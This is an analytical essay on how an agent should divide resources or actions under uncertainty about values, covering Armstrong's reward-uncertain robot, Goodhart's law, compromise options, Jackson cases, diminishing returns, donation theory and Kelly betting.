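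Weaker evidence is worth less. A test that identifies the right hypothesis 80% of the time raises the expected value to 0.8, before its cost. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, since the agent would do equally well by funding project A without it. For moral hypotheses, the test might involve thinking instead of observing, and *Moral Uncertainty* uses the value of moral information to argue about how much ethical reflection and study are worth. The chance to gather evidence still doesn't lead the agent to split its money between the projects. The agent holds the money back for a while, then gives it all to one project based on better credences.

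The most doubtful of the four premises is that each reward function has an equal chance of being favored. Armstrong expects the simple stand-ins people write down for their values to leave out something crucial, so the right reward function will be more complicated than its rivals. Many learning methods give simpler candidates a higher starting probability, so a robot that uses one will predictably give the right function a low credence. Suppose the right function is rated more probable only one time in ten. Its supporter can then expect 0.1 per turn from a robot that follows the more probable function and 0.25 from one that walks back and forth, and should prefer the second robot.

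Armstrong says that in that situation it would be foolish to keep maximizing the weighted sum, and that one should instead find a way to make the right function more probable or, as a second best, force the robot to be fairer between the candidates. This order of preference seems correct. If a designer knows that the robot gives complicated functions too little credence, the natural response is to correct the credences. A robot with linear reward functions will still go to one end and stay there after the correction. Fairness is useful when the designer knows that something is wrong with the list of candidates but can't say what. If the right function isn't on the list, fairness helps only to the extent that some of the listed functions resemble it.

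In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what a designer could achieve knowing only that a stand-in tends to fail when someone maximizes it. Let P be the stand-in and W the error, so that the true utility is P + W. If every error W is as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel out and the agent maximizes P. But errors are not usually symmetrical. In Armstrong's example, P is the number of straight pieces of metal a factory makes, and the true utility is the number of nails. A powerful agent that maximizes P will produce ever more metal and hardly any nails. With the opposite error, the true utility would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. If the designer tells the agent that maximizing P would be worse than some default policy, this rules out errors of that kind. The remaining errors no longer cancel out, so the agent stops maximizing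 P alone.

One reader objected that the agent might find a different policy that scores almost as high on P and is nearly as bad. Ruling out one policy helps little unless the designer also knows something about how the errors are structured. Armstrong says that this fact alone is not enough to find the true utility. But the fact is still information about which hypotheses are likely, and an agent can use it without adopting a new decision rule.

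### Projects that serve more than one hypothesis

Many projects do some good on several hypotheses, contrary to the premise of mutual exclusivity. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world to show what difference this makes:

| Square | Reward on U_L | Reward on U_R | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| LR | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| RL | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |

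The robot now goes to LR and stays there. Both reward functions are still linear, since every turn on a square is worth as much as the last, and the robot still maximizes the ordinary weighted sum. Yet it chooses a compromise square that is not the best under either function. It would go back to the left square only if its credence in U_L rose above 62.5%.

If every hypothesis is linear, an agent therefore has no reason to split its budget among projects, unless there is a limit on how much one project can use. The expected value of a split is an average of what each project would be worth if it received the whole budget, and the best single project is at least as good as that average. That project may not rank first under any one hypothesis, so the agent may still have strong reasons to look for one that does well under several.

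Dividing the money can be a poor substitute for finding such a project. In another case from Kaczmarek and his co-authors, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating more happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is bad. She can fund a fertility program, a contraception program or mosquito nets. The fertility program is worth 10 on utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, the contraception program is worth the reverse, and the nets are worth 3 on both. These values are proportional to the money spent. If Jane gives half her money to each of the first two programs, their effects cancel out on both theories. The nets have an expected value of 3, and they remain the best choice as long as her credence in utilitarianism is between 0.35 and 0.65. At a credence of 0.6, splitting the money between fertility and contraception in proportion to her credences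 would have an expected value of only 0.4.

Hypotheses can also interfere with each other. In a further version of Armstrong's example, one square gives 1.5 on U_L and −0.1 on U_R, and another gives the reverse. The expected reward on the first is about 0.70, so the robot goes there. If U_R is right, the outcome is now worse than if the robot had done nothing. A supporter of U_R would still accept this policy in advance, because the average of 1.5 and −0.1 is 0.7, which beats the 0.5 that the plain squares offer. If the loss on U_R were more than about 0.5, the robot would choose the plain left square instead.

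Armstrong originally called this a "negative-sum" interaction but withdrew the term when an anonymous reader pointed out that it didn't fit, since the rewards on the harmful square add up to 1.4 and those on LR to only 1.2. The harm arises because the best outcome on one function scores badly on the other. Competition for a limited budget need not cause such harm, since money spent on one project is merely unavailable for the other. Armstrong is more worried about directly opposed values, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters. If some possible futures are worse than extinction on one candidate function, a robot that acts on a rival function could do far more damage than one that merely neglects the right function.

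### The shape of the frontier

A single graph can show these cases. The horizontal axis shows an option's utility on hypothesis A, and the vertical axis shows its utility on hypothesis B. The *frontier* consists of the options for which every alternative that is better on one hypothesis is worse on the other. Points with the same expected value lie on a straight line, and the credences determine its slope. To maximize V, the agent slides this line outward without changing its slope and chooses the last available option the line touches.

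In the two-project budget with linear hypotheses, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The sliding line last touches it at one end, unless the two lines are parallel. If the frontier bows outward, the last point of contact is usually somewhere in the middle and moves gradually as the credences change. The table below compares the straight frontier with a quarter circle between the same endpoints. Each pair gives the utility on A and then on B.

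| Credence in A | Choice on the straight frontier | Choice on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.11) |
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 0.501 | (1, 0) | (0.709, 0.706) |
| 0.499 | (0, 1) | (0.706, 0.709) |
| 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0.55, 0.83) |

An error of a fraction of a percentage point in the agent's credence can reverse its choice completely on the straight frontier, but makes almost no difference on the quarter circle. Armstrong therefore thinks we can tolerate mistakes about values more easily when the frontier is rounded. Rescaling the utilities leaves a straight frontier straight. If every utility on hypothesis B counts double, the agent switches projects at a credence of 2/3 in A instead of 1/2, but it still switches all at once.

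A single good compromise is enough to push a frontier outward. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options with utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If the agent's credence in A is p, the first and last options are worth p and 1 − p, while the middle one is worth 0.7 whatever p is. An agent that maximizes V should therefore choose the middle option whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the same range in which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that their bargaining rule selects it. More generally, a compromise worth m on both hypotheses is best when p is between 1 − m and m. If m is less than 0.5, the compromise lies below the straight line between the extremes, and the agent should never choose it.

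Sometimes a compromise appears only when an agent considers several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. On a utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better, but the choice of charity matters far more, and the money should go to reducing extinction risk. On a commonsense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing is far more important. The theories conflict on each decision, and neither decision alone has a compromise option. Across both decisions, however, Jenny can let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories. Following one theory in both decisions scores 10 on that theory and −10 on the other. If the theories' scales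 are comparable, the compromise has the highest expected value unless Jenny is more than 95% sure of one theory. She would also reach it by maximizing expected value in each decision separately, because the theory with more at stake would determine each choice.

The frontier also matters for the rescaling that Armstrong recommends. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah is choosing among grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans:

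| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and he rescales each theory so that its worst available option counts as 0 and its best as 1. Without the migraine research, eradicating the disease is worth 0.7, and the cash and the leaflets are worth 0.5 each. Adding the migraine research increases the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so rescaling shrinks the differences among the other three projects on that theory. The cash is now worth 0.93 and the disease program 0.91, so he should fund the cash. His choice has changed because of an application he would never have accepted. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt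 suggest measuring the spread of each theory's values only among options on the frontier, which would exclude the migraine research and make the disease program the best choice again.

### Jackson cases

Philosophers knew well before the debate about moral uncertainty that the best choice under uncertainty can be an option that is certain not to turn out best. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson's article *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). In Field's retelling in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, a doctor has a patient with a minor skin complaint and can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug B will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs A and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe B, although she knows one of the other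 drugs would be better.

Field calls a situation a Jackson case if the agent should choose an option they know is not the best, and choosing anything else would be unacceptably reckless. The chimpanzee example from *Moral Uncertainty* has the same structure, since the option the agent should choose is slightly wrong on both views. An agent that picks the option most likely to be right will never choose correctly in such cases, because the safe option has no chance of being right. The agent also has to consider the size of the possible gains and losses.

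The doctor's possible loss is much larger than her possible gain. If a cure is worth 1, relief 0.8 and death −100, then at even credences drug B has an expected value of 0.8 and each of the others −49.5. She would have to be about 99.8% sure that drug A was the cure before prescribing it. In Field's general table of a Jackson case, the risky options are worth either +100 or −100, and the safe one is worth 0. At even credences, all three have an expected value of 0, so an agent that maximizes expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Anyone who thinks that choosing a risky option would still be reckless must either believe that the possible loss is really larger than the possible gain, or accept some aversion to risk across hypotheses.

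A middle option also has to be good enough, given the credences, to be the best choice. Kaczmarek and his co-authors imagine that 10 giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. If the rescuer does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. On Peter Singer's view, which gives all creatures with moral standing the same status, blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10, blocking the canaries' shaft 20 and doing nothing 18. On Shelly Kagan's view, with a canary counting for a quarter of a giraffe, the values are 10, 5 and 9. Doing nothing is the natural compromise, and at equal credences it is worth 13.5, against 12.5 for saving all the canaries. It stops being the best choice if the rescuer's credence in Singer's view rises above 2/3 or falls below 1/9. A slightly worse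 compromise would not be the best choice even at equal credences. Kaczmarek and his co-authors' table values doing nothing at only 16 and 8, which does not match the number of survivors, and on those figures saving the canaries would be better, by 12.5 to 12.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think a person need not choose a safe option merely because she is unsure which moral theory is true, since her beliefs about what is morally permissible have no bearing on how we should assess her actions. They still think the doctor should prescribe the safe drug when she is unsure about the medical facts. Weatherson gives the example of Martha, who prefers steak to tofu and has concluded, without being certain, that eating meat is permissible. He thinks it would not be wrong for her to order the steak.

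Field replies that the two kinds of uncertainty only seem different because the examples differ in other ways, such as how uncertain the person is, how much is at stake and how good her evidence is. Martha's case seems a poor test. Field illustrates it by giving steak 20 units of pleasure and tofu 5, and setting the moral badness of eating meat at 10 if it is wrong. If we simply subtract the badness from the pleasure, Martha should order steak even if she is sure that eating meat is wrong, so her uncertainty makes no difference. A better comparison with the doctor is Field's example of Tanishka, whose patient wants her to amputate a healthy leg that he feels is not his. Amputating respects his autonomy but harms him. Refusing, and keeping him under surveillance so that he does not attempt it himself, protects him but restricts his freedom. Tanishka does not know which consideration matters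 more, and either course could be a serious wrong. She can also refer him for psychiatric therapy, which would probably relieve some of his symptoms. If she should choose the therapy for the same reason that the doctor should choose drug B, then Harman and Weatherson are mistaken. Even if they are right, their argument concerns moral praise and blame, and gives no reason for a person who is unsure what she will want in ten years, or a robot that is unsure of its reward, to ignore a good compromise.

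## Diminishing returns and the divided budget

The two-project budget has no equivalent of the doctor's safe drug. But if returns diminish, an agent may still have reason to fund both projects, because the first units it spends on project B can do more expected good than the last units it spends on project A.

Suppose utility on each hypothesis is √(x/100), and the agent plans to give each project 50 units. If hypothesis A is right, one more unit for project A adds about 0.007 to utility, which is an expected gain of 0.0042 at a credence of 0.6. Taking that unit from project B has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.007, or 0.0028, so the agent should move it. Each further unit it moves gains a little less and loses a little more. The gain and the loss are equal when project A has 69.2 units and project B has 30.8, and the agent should stop there.

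More generally, let u′(x) be the *marginal utility* at x, meaning the rate at which utility rises as spending increases. If the best division is a split, it satisfies

p u_A′(x) = q u_B′(100 − x)

where p and q are the credences in hypotheses A and B. In words, credence times marginal utility must be equal on both hypotheses. If both utility functions are concave, no division beats one that satisfies this equation, because moving money in either direction costs at least as much as it gains.

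In the square-root example, the best split has an expected value of 0.721, against 0.707 for an even split and 0.6 for giving everything to project A. Most of the benefit therefore comes from funding both projects, and the exact shares matter much less. The frontier in this example is the quarter circle from the earlier comparison.

### How curvature affects the shares

A simple family of utility functions has marginal utility x^(−g), where g measures curvature. A linear function has g = 0, a square root has g = 0.5, and a logarithm has g = 1. If project A gets x units and project B gets y, the equation above becomes p/x^g = q/y^g, so

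x/y = (p/q)^(1/g)

The table gives the shares of projects A and B in percent.

| Curvature g | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 / 31 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 |
| 2 | 55 / 45 | 75 / 25 |

Budget shares equal credences only when utility is logarithmic. With less curvature, the agent gives the more probable hypothesis a share larger than its credence, and with more curvature it moves toward an even split. At g = 0.5 and a credence of 0.9, the agent still hedges, but giving project B 1.2 units raises the expected value only from 0.900 to 0.906.

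When g is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so we can't scale it to run from 0 to 1. The table assumes instead that both hypotheses have the same marginal utility at equal spending. The 25 units that project B gets at a credence of 0.1 don't depend on zero spending being infinitely bad. If we replaced the curve below 10 units with a straight line of the same slope as the curve at 10, the utility of spending nothing would be finite, and 75/25 would still be the best split.

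Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, derive the same rule for a gambler who stakes all her money on a horse race, though she is uncertain about a fact rather than about what is valuable. At equal odds, her stakes on any two horses should have the ratio (p/q)^(1/g), where p and q are the horses' chances of winning. They also cover unequal odds, which correspond to projects that produce different amounts of good per unit of money.

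Suppose that project B produces twice as much per unit as project A, and the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. At g = 0.5, project A's share falls from 69% to 53%. At g = 1, it stays at 60%. At g = 2, it rises from 55% to 63%, even though project A is now the less productive one. When returns diminish this quickly, project B needs less money to reach the point where more output hardly matters, so the agent can spend more on project A.

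Curvature also makes mistakes about scale less serious. If all the utilities under hypothesis B are doubled, an agent with linear hypotheses moves its whole budget from project A to project B. At g = 2, the same change lowers project A's share only from 55% to 46%.

### When a concave function still leads to a corner choice

In the power family, the marginal utility of the first unit is infinite whenever g is above zero, so every hypothesis with a positive credence gets some money. Many concave functions do not have this property. Consider

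u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s)

This function has a ceiling of 1, and s sets how quickly utility approaches it. Each s units of spending close about 63% of the remaining distance. If both projects receive money, the equal-marginal-value rule gives

x − y = s ln(p/q)

The agent gives project A a head start of s ln(p/q) units and divides anything left over equally. If the head start is larger than the budget, project A gets everything. The table again gives percentage shares of a 100-unit budget.

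| s | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54 / 46 | 72 / 28 |
| 200 | 91 / 9 | 100 / 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

All six cases have concave, bounded utility functions, but in three of them the budget is too small to come near the ceiling, and the agent spends it all on one project. At s = 200, spending the whole budget on one project brings utility only 39% of the way to the ceiling, and the first unit is worth 1.65 times as much as the last. When both hypotheses have the same concave function, project B gets money only if this ratio exceeds p/q, the ratio of the credences. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, p/q is 1.5, so project B gets a little. At 0.9 and 0.1, p/q is 9, so project B gets nothing until the budget exceeds 439 units.

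With power utilities, the percentages stay the same at every budget, but with exponential utilities, the head start is a fixed number of units, so the shares approach 50/50 as the budget grows.

Search planners have used the exponential model since the Second World War, when the US Navy needed efficient ways to find submarines. In *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, Hong (2023) gives an example with two areas, where the target is in the first with probability p and in the second with a smaller probability q. The chance of finding it with y units of effort in the right area is 1 − e^(−y). The searchers should work only in the first area until they have spent ln(p/q) units, then divide any further effort equally between the two. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, they start on the second area after about 2.2 units.

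Hong objects that this plan maximizes the chance of success only according to the searchers' own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the target is in the first area, they would have done better with a higher starting probability for that area. This is correct, but the only plan that always maximizes the true chance is to put all the effort where the target is, and the searchers don't know where that is. An agent that divides its budget between value hypotheses is in the same position.

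### Armstrong's robot with diminishing rewards

Armstrong thinks that diminishing returns explain much of our unease about his robot, which goes to the left square and stays there. He therefore considers a version in which, after n turns on a square, the next turn there yields 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1, if that square's reward function is correct. (The formula is undefined at n = 0, so let the first turn yield 1.) Future rewards also count slightly less than present ones, because otherwise the robot would have no best policy. Armstrong concludes that the robot will visit both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate and any credences above zero. He finds this behavior much less like a case of Goodhart's law, even though the returns diminish very slowly.

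A robot that visits both squares infinitely often may still hedge very little. If we ignore walking time, the robot should always choose the square where credence times the next reward is higher. This is true at any discount rate, because the rewards on each square only fall. Suppose its credence in the left square's function is 0.99. The robot should first move right when 0.99/(log n + 1) drops below 0.01. With natural logarithms, this takes e^98 turns, or about 4 × 10^42. A robot that had taken a billion turns a second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10^27. Walking time would delay the move further.

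At a credence of 0.6, the robot first moves right after only two turns. But it must then keep 1 + log n about 1.5 times as large for the left square as for the right, so its turns on the left grow roughly as the 1.5th power of its turns on the right. After 1,000 turns on the left, it has spent about 72 on the right, or 7% of the total. After a million turns on the left, the right square's share is 0.7% and still falling toward zero.

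This happens because the curvature of the robot's utility function decreases over time. In the notation of the power family, g is 1/(log n + 1), which falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 turns. If the marginal reward fell as the square root of n instead, g would stay at 0.5 and the right square would keep about 31% of the turns. Diminishing returns can prevent an all-or-nothing choice, as Armstrong says, but only if they diminish fast enough.

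A model in Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has stronger curvature. An agent has 1,000 units to invest in variables that humans might care about. It knows that humans care about 5 particular variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. If it maximizes only the average of the 5 known variables, it invests 200 units in each and raises each to about 14, which suggests a square-root function. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105 that humans care about, it invests something in all 1,005 variables.

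If all the variables are equally easy to raise, the rule for g = 0.5 gives each known variable 100 times as much as each uncertain one, because the credences are 1 and 0.1. That comes to about 67 units for each known variable and 0.67 for each uncertain one. But there are so many uncertain variables that together they receive two thirds of the budget. An agent can therefore hedge heavily overall even if it gives hardly anything to any one unlikely hypothesis.

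### Small donors and large causes

A curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. *The one charity theorem* applies this to donations. If utility depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, a small gift changes utility by approximately the size of the gift times the charity's marginal utility at its current funding. The donor's problem is therefore linear, and the whole gift should go to the charity with the highest marginal utility, barring a tie.

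Landsburg (1997) made this kind of argument in *Giving your all*, an article for the online magazine *Slate*. A donor's first $100 for heart research leaves heart disease about as large a problem as before, so the reasons for giving the first $100 there apply equally to the second. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees that one charity is best in simple cases. He also argues that people should not be risk-averse when they choose on behalf of others, which rules out another possible reason to split donations.

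We can estimate how straight the curve is. In the power family, a gift lowers a cause's marginal utility by a fraction of about g times the ratio of the gift to the cause's existing funding. If g is 2 and someone gives $1,000 to a cause that already has $10 million, marginal utility falls by 0.02%. Splitting the $1,000 between two such causes would be best only if their credence-weighted marginal utilities were already within about 0.02% of each other.

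The approximation also works for larger amounts than people might expect. Kenneth Arrow showed that anyone who maximizes the expected value of a smooth utility function should accept a small enough stake in any favorable bet. Matthew Rabin argues in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that such a person should be nearly indifferent to risk even at stakes of $1,000 or more. Armstrong draws a similar contrast between small and large changes to the world. Two small changes may cancel out exactly in value, but he expects that making both a million times larger would usually leave the world much worse.

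*The one charity theorem* applies even to donors who are unsure of their own preferences, because they can include this uncertainty in the utility function. It advises them to make a good guess at which charity is best and give everything to it. This is sound only if they base the guess on an average over the hypotheses about their preferences, not just on the most probable one.

The theorem has exceptions, such as when a charity is so small that one gift noticeably changes its marginal utility, or when two charities each need a known small sum to reach a goal. A crowdfunding campaign with a fixed target usually isn't an exception, because the donor doesn't know what others will give, so the chance of success rises smoothly with the size of the gift.

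The small donor's choice also depends on what others have already given. Under the square-root hypotheses with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the best split gives project A 2.25 times as much as project B. If others have given 50 units to each project, any donor with up to 62.5 units should give them all to project A. If others have given 80 units to project A and 20 to project B, a donor with one unit should give it to project B, even though hypothesis B is less probable.

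Many donors who each choose one project can therefore produce the 69/31 split together, as long as they give in turn and can see the totals. If a hundred donors with one unit each all choose project A at once, the expected value is 0.6 instead of 0.721. They could avoid this by each dividing their unit 69/31, which is a good reason for a small donor to split when coordination is difficult.

A large funder can't assume that returns stay constant as it spends more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, divides its money among several worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* gives as one reason that each worldview has a limited number of highly cost-effective opportunities, so concentrating on one would mean funding weak projects there while neglecting strong ones elsewhere. It also says that smaller donors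 may sensibly focus on a single area. Coefficient Giving finds another argument more compelling, which is that worldviews may have no common scale. The argument from diminishing returns requires a common scale but no change to the formula for V.

### Uncertainty about the curvature

An agent that doesn't know how quickly returns diminish can treat each possible curve as a separate value hypothesis. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in hypothesis A and 0.4 in hypothesis B, and each hypothesis is equally likely to have a linear or a square-root utility function. The agent then has four hypotheses, with credences of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If each function rises from 0 with no funding to 1 with the whole budget, the best split is about 85% for A and 15% for B. This is between the best splits when both functions are known to be linear (100/0) and when both are known to be square roots (69/31).

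A wrong guess about curvature can lower expected value only slightly. If both functions are square roots, an agent that uses the 55/45 split for g = 2 gets an expected value of 0.713 instead of 0.721. If the functions are linear and the agent uses the split for square roots, it loses more, getting 0.54 instead of 0.6.

A more serious worry is that the candidates with the slowest diminishing returns will dominate the average. Suppose the first unit of spending is worth 1 on every candidate. Under each of hypotheses A and B, the agent is 99% sure that marginal utility falls as e^(−x/20), and gives a 1% probability to a linear candidate, on which it never falls. With a budget of 100 units, that 1% hardly matters, and the best split between projects A and B is about 55/45. With a budget of 1,000, the best split is 894/106, but it would be 504/496 if the agent had ruled out the linear candidates.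 With a budget of 10,000, project B still gets 106 units and project A gets the rest.

After the first hundred units or so for each project, the exponential candidates have almost reached their ceilings, so nearly all the remaining expected value comes from the linear ones. The agent then gives the rest of its budget to the more probable hypothesis, as it would if both hypotheses were linear. This is the right decision if the 1% credence and the common scale are correct. But an agent may have included the linear candidates only as a precaution, without thinking much about how likely they are, and they now determine how most of a large budget is spent.

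Armstrong recommends rescaling reward functions that are unusually easy to satisfy, but this helps only a little here. If every candidate function is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the budget of 1,000 units, project B gets 184 units instead of 106. With a budget of 10,000 units, it gets 230, just over 2% of the budget.

Another response is to average the *splits* instead of the utilities. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* proposes this for donors who are unsure which model of the world is correct. The donor works out the best allocation under each model and averages them, weighted by each model's probability. If we treat the two shapes as the models, the method gives 509 units to project A and 491 to project B, so the linear candidates have only a small influence. This split lowers the expected value by about 3% on the original scale. A commenter pointed out that the allocation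 might not be optimal even under model uncertainty, and the post's author agreed that the last step is averaging, not maximizing. An agent that finds the 894/106 split absurd should first check whether it really believes there is a 1% chance that the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much as the first.

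## Logarithmic utility, Kelly betting and shares equal to credences

Someone torn between two causes might give each a share of the budget equal to their credence in it. Logarithmic utility is the only power utility for which this split is optimal. The short proof covers any number of hypotheses.

Let hypothesis i have credence pᵢ, and let its utility be the natural logarithm of sᵢ, the share of the budget that goes to its project. The expected value across hypotheses is then

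V = p₁ ln s₁ + … + pₙ ln sₙ

If every share equals its credence, V is p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ. Any other division changes V by

p₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + pₙ ln(sₙ/pₙ)

For any positive t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1, so each term pᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) is at most sᵢ − pᵢ. The shares and the credences each add up to 1, so the terms add up to at most 0, and they reach 0 only when every share equals its credence. The proportional split therefore has a higher V than any other division.

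As with the square root, small departures from the optimal split reduce V only slightly. Splitting the two-project budget evenly lowers V by 0.02, about as much as losing 2% of the budget would.

Doubling project B's productivity left the logarithmic split at 60/40 because it only changes the utility from ln s to ln 2 + ln s, and the added constant doesn't affect the best split. But the split depends on how much utility is at stake under each hypothesis. If every unit of utility under hypothesis B counts double, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the best split is 43/57. Shares equal credences only if doubling a project's funding matters equally under every hypothesis.

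### Kelly's gambler

The gambler at the horse race would follow the same rule if her utility were logarithmic. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable wire while he can still bet at even odds. Staking everything on every tip would maximize his expected wealth, but a wrong tip would eventually leave him broke. Kelly instead had him stake the fraction of his money that makes his wealth grow fastest in the long run, which is the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth at each bet. At even odds, this fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

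Garrabrant (2022), in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, gives a simpler case. He has 100 dollars and can bet at even odds on a coin that he knows has a 60% chance of landing heads. Betting all 100 dollars on heads gives the highest expected wealth, 120 dollars, but also a 40% chance of ending with nothing. Kelly's rule is to bet 20 dollars on heads. He would then have 120 dollars after heads and 80 after tails, or 104 on average.

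At fair odds, where the bookmaker takes no cut, this is the same problem as dividing the two-project budget between logarithmic hypotheses. A dollar on heads and a dollar on tails cancel out, so betting 20 dollars on heads and keeping 80 is the same as betting 60 on heads and 40 on tails. Money on the losing side is worthless, like money spent on project B if hypothesis A is right, while money on the winning side doubles, which only adds the constant ln 2 to the logarithm. Kelly observed that his gambler "ignores the posted odds", just as the agent ignores the projects' productivity.

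The gambler still needs a reason to maximize the logarithm of his money rather than the money itself. Writers have offered three reasons: that money has logarithmic utility, that Kelly bettors almost always end up richer, and that the rule is fair to every possible outcome. These reasons may not all apply to values. A gambler learns how each game ended and bets again with what he has left, whereas an agent may divide its budget between value hypotheses once and never find out which was right.

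### If utility really is logarithmic

Abram Demski, in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, argues that the best case for Kelly betting assumes logarithmic utility. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about values. If each hypothesis assigns utility that is logarithmic in resources, the proportional split maximizes V whether or not the agent ever learns anything. This follows from ordinary diminishing returns and needs no new decision rule.

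The assumption is strong. On a logarithmic hypothesis, going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, and every further doubling adds the same amount, without limit. Garrabrant rejects this even for money, because he thinks utilities are bounded. Demski thinks it is roughly right for money and cites research on income and well-being, but that research is poor evidence about how much a second nature reserve adds if nature has value in itself.

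### Many bets in a row

Suppose the gambler can bet on ten flips of the coin. If he bets everything on heads each time, he has a 0.6% chance of ending with $102,400 and otherwise ends with nothing, so his average is $619. If he follows Kelly's rule, his average is $148, but the most likely result, six heads and four tails, leaves him with $122. Kelly claimed that over an endless series of bets, his gambler will with probability one get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He added that this has "nothing to do with" the value the gambler attaches to money. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post by the blogger SimonM to which Demski was replying, also holds that Kelly betting is about repeated bets.

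In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that over many plays someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than him, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk. A strategy that almost always comes out ahead can have a lower expected utility, because it may fall far behind in the rare exceptions.

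A player with linear utility can't plan as if the typical result will occur, because even results close to it can change his expected wealth. Demski imagines 100 flips of a fair coin, where heads triples the stake and tails loses it. A player who stakes half his money each time doubles his wealth on heads and halves it on tails. If he starts with 100 dollars, he ends with 100 after exactly 50 heads, but with 400 after 51 heads and 25 after 49. Those last two results average 212.50 dollars.

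A subtler argument is that the prospect of future bets might make almost anyone value money logarithmically today, but it fails for some utility functions. Future bets can change what money is worth now. In another of Demski's examples, someone needs 5 dollars for the bus and can make one double-or-nothing bet on an even chance, so having 2.50 dollars is worth half as much as having the full fare. But Demski also cites the economist Mossin, who showed that for a family of power functions, future bets leave the value of present money unchanged, so people with those functions never become Kelly bettors.

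According to *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026), an investor with a power utility and a long horizon chooses the portfolio that a Kelly bettor with the wrong probabilities would choose. Those probabilities are too optimistic if the investor's utility curves less than the logarithm and too pessimistic if it curves more. On Garrabrant's coin, an investor with g = 2 bets 10 dollars, as a Kelly bettor would if heads had a 55% chance. An investor with g = 0.5 bets about 38 dollars, as if the chance were 69%. Neither bet moves toward 20 dollars with more rounds.

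In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2011) tries to justify the logarithm without appealing to utility. He averages the growth rate of a gambler's wealth over time instead of averaging the wealth over possible outcomes, and notes that the resulting formula is equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Demski objects that choosing to average the growth rate rather than the gain in dollars already amounts to choosing the logarithm.

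Even if the long-run argument is right about gambling, it doesn't apply to an agent that divides a budget between values. One reason is that the agent's spending doesn't return money it can reinvest. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Kelly wrote that this gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and that with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. A donor with a fixed yearly budget is in much the same position. People seem to treat gambles differently depending on whether gains compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects chose as if their utility were close to logarithmic when gambles multiplied their wealth, and close to linear when gambles added to it.

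The other obstacle is that Kelly relied on the law of large numbers, which applies to repeated coin tosses because each toss is independent, but a value hypothesis that is right or wrong in one year is right or wrong in every year. An agent that funds project A for 50 years has a 60% chance of having served the right hypothesis every year and a 40% chance of never having done so, so its wins and losses don't average out over time.

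### Possible selves as owners

Garrabrant's own argument for Kelly betting doesn't depend on repeated bets. Before he looks at the coin, he has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. The heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist, so a dollar given to that self is worth 1.5 times as much in expectation, and maximizing expected wealth gives it everything. Garrabrant proposes instead that each self owns a share of the money equal to its probability, so betting all 100 dollars on heads would take money that belongs to the tails-self. The heads-self bets its 60 dollars on heads and the tails-self bets its 40 on tails, for a net bet of 20 dollars on heads.

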